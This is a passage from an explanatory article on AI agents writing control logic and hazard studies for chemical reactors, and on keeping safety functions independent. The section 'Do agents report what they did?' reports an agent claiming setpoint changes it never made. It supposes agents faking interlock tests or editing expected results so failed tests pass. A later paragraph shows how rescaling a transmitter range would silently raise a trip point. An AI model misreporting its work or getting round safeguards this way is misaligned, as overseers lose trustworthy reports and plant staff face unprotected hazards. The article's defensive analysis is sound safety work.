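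Independent mistakes would rarely match like this, but one shared misreading can cause it. Kim and colleagues found an example among the 11 programs with a completed proof. A gripper had to release a workpiece onto a receiver, and a signal turned on once the receiver had the workpiece. The AI took the signal to mean that the receiver was ready. It wrote a program that waited for the signal before releasing the workpiece, and properties that required the same thing. The model checker had no model of the equipment, so it treated the signal as able to turn on at any time, and the proof succeeded. In the simulation, the gripper never released the workpiece, because the signal could not turn on until it did.

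That error did no damage, but a similar one could. Suppose a signal means that the controller has commanded the reactor's cooling pump to start, but an agent takes it to mean that the pump is running. The agent's code opens the feed valve when the signal arrives, and the property to be proved requires only that the signal come before the valve opens. The proof would succeed even if the pump had seized.

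Having the model write tests in a separate session helps, but it has limits. Chen and colleagues had each model write its tests before any code existed and hid those tests from the session that wrote the code. With this and compiler repairs, the share of correct programs rose from 75 to 83 percent. They caution that both sessions use the same model and requirements, so a shared misunderstanding can appear in both the code and the expected results.

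### Hazard studies that start from an AI draft

Missing a hazard is worse than setting a wrong limit, because nobody designs protection against a hazard that was never identified. Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that an AI-drafted hazard analysis narrows what its reviewers look for. They spend their time checking the listed hazards, adopt the draft's way of dividing up the problem, and doubt their own ideas when the draft does not include them. Managers who have seen a draft appear in minutes may also allow less time for the analysis.

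In a hypothetical reactor with 100 hazards, an engineer working alone would find 80 and an AI would find 50. If they work separately and their misses are unrelated, their combined list has 90. If the engineer instead starts from the AI's list and, as a result, finds only 40 percent of the 50 hazards it lacks, the combined list has 70, fewer than the 80 the engineer would have found alone.

The numbers are invented. Siddique's argument is mainly theoretical, and its figure of 60 to 70 percent for the share of reviewers' effort spent on verification is an estimate. But experiments on automation bias broadly support the argument, and drafts can be poor. Siddique cites a test of four leading language models on hazard studies for process plants, in which only 19 to 37 percent of the scenarios were valid. Current models may well do better, but better drafts could also lead reviewers to search less.

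The engineers can do their own study first and then ask the AI what they missed, or both can work separately and compare the results. Either approach takes longer than correcting the AI's draft, but it keeps the AI from influencing the engineers' own list.

The tools can also fail in ways that a reviewer of one document would not notice. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) presents a language-model tool for hazard analysis that its developers applied to the tool itself. The hazards identified include details leaking in from an earlier session about a different system, and a single run being presented as if another would give the same answer. For example, an agent that worked on the thick-walled reactor in the morning might carry that reactor's limits into the afternoon's study of the other one.

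### Do agents report what they did?

An agent's account of its work can also be wrong. In Joo and Kim's air-drying plant, one agent reported setpoint changes it had never made. An agent that prepares safeguards could likewise report an interlock test it never ran, or change the expected result so that a failed test passes. This one case is a reason for precaution, but it does not show how often agents would misreport or alter safeguard tests.

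Coding scores do not measure this kind of conduct. Kim and colleagues measured the success rates in the table without giving GPT-5.5 any tools, so those rates cannot show how it would behave with access to the test files.

Using one agent to check another may not solve this. A reviewing agent that relies on the coding agent's report can accept a false claim in it. The two agents' failures may therefore not be independent, even when they use different models.

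An agent's report could also fail to mention that the agent couldn't open a file. In a hazard study, that file could be the reactor's data sheet, and a reviewer who sees only the finished study might not realise that the agent guessed the reactor's pressure limit. The reviewer therefore also needs a log of the files the agent opened.

### Keeping the safeguards independent

Separate credentials are the easiest protection to set up. The agent's account can allow it to edit the control program but not the safety program, the alarm limits or the test records. An agent that proposes a change should not have an account that can approve it. Correctly configured permissions stop the agent from changing the safeguards directly, but an engineer could still copy a wrong trip setting from the agent's report.

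Physical write protection is harder for an AI agent to bypass than a password. Some safety controllers have a key switch and accept a new program only when a person has turned the key, which an agent cannot do. The protection disappears if staff leave the key in the programming position after a change, so the control room should have an alarm for that.

The sensors need the same protection. Suppose the safety transmitter sends a current from 4 to 20 milliamps to represent 0 to 4,000 kPa. An agent with access to maintenance software could change the transmitter's range to 0 to 5,000 kPa without altering the safety controller's program or moving its key from the locked position. At a real pressure of 3,000 kPa, the transmitter would then send 13.6 milliamps, which the controller would still read as 2,400 kPa. A trip set at 3,000 kPa would not act until the real pressure reached 3,750 kPa.

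Using different tools to write the control and safety programs makes some shared errors less likely. For example, the owner might use an AI tool for the control program and have engineers write the short safety program with conventional software. Two AI tools from different suppliers would be less independent, because their models may have been trained on similar data. Using two suppliers also would not protect against a wrong number in a document that both tools read.

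Conventional checks can share an AI model's errors when both rely on the same documents. In *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control*, Schall (2026) confined a language model to observing a simulated plant and making proposals. Conventional software then compared each proposal with the piping diagram and a list of forbidden actions. Depending on the scenario, the model made unsafe proposals in 10 to 70 percent of runs, and the software caught every one that fell into the categories it covered. However, the model also reads the piping diagram. If the diagram shows a valve that is no longer there, the model may propose using it and the software may approve the proposal.

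Keeping the source of the numbers separate therefore matters most. A safety engineer should work out the reactor's alarm and trip settings from the vessel's original data before seeing the agent's values. In the two-reactor example, the engineer would calculate 2,800 and 3,000 kPa, and the mismatch with the agent's 3,100 and 3,300 kPa would reveal the misread column. An engineer who is asked only whether 3,100 kPa looks reasonable may approve it, particularly after many routine requests.

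Having an engineer derive the alarms and interlocks independently uses up some of the time the AI saves. Koziolek and colleagues estimate that an engineer needs one to two hours to write the control logic for one section of a plant, and that their tool saves 94 to 96 percent of that labour. A job that takes 90 minutes by hand would then take about five with the tool. If the independent derivation adds half an hour, the total is still roughly 60 percent less than doing the job by hand.

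People should also run the final tests on the real equipment, using expected values from the safety engineer's sheet. If a technician applies 2,800 kPa to the pressure transmitter and hears no alarm, they have found the misread column, even if the paperwork is consistent. The test equipment should record every scan when the logic depends on timing.

A safeguard that passed a test may no longer pass after a later edit. In the software that Tu and colleagues built, any edit by the agent cancels all earlier results. The software also compares the agent's claims of success with its own log, and counts a check as not done if the log does not support the claim. A plant could apply the same rule about edits to its alarm limits and transmitter ranges, so that even a small, late correction by an agent would require retesting the safeguard.

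### Standards for agents are still in progress

ISO/IEC 22440 is meant to extend functional safety standards to AI. It will have three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* for the guidance includes the use of AI to design, develop and verify safety functions, which agents have begun to do. ISO/IEC's project record shows that the comment period for the committee draft of the examples closed on 11 April 2026. In late May, Belliardi, secretary of the international committee for industrial automation (IEC TC 65), listed all three parts as in progress. Siddique notes that an annex to the requirements deals with qualifying AI tools but has no model of how their output affects the people who review it.

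IEC 63718, a planned series of standards on industrial agents and multi-agent systems, was also in progress in May. Its first five parts will cover fundamentals, development, application, design patterns and performance indicators, and the last four were still in preparation. Until the series is published, the existing safety and security standards apply.

Belliardi's slides, which give a personal view, list problems with applying those standards to agents. The standards rely on defined roles, but agents can change roles. The standards also call for an estimate of risk, which is difficult when the same input can produce different outputs. Engineers may be unable to audit an agent's decisions or to patch one faulty component without retraining the model. The list also includes software from sources that nobody has fully vetted, little experience with the protocols agents use to communicate,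 and testing methods that are still at an early stage.

Incidents may also be impossible to reproduce. After the reactor trips without an alarm, an investigator could give the agent the same document and see it choose the correct column. Finding the cause would then depend on a record of what the agent read and wrote the first time, kept where the agent cannot change it.

For manufacturing systems that rely heavily on AI, Belliardi considers security standards more urgent than safety standards, and further behind. One reason is that functional safety depends on cybersecurity. A correct trip setting protects the reactor only as long as no unauthorised person or agent can change it.
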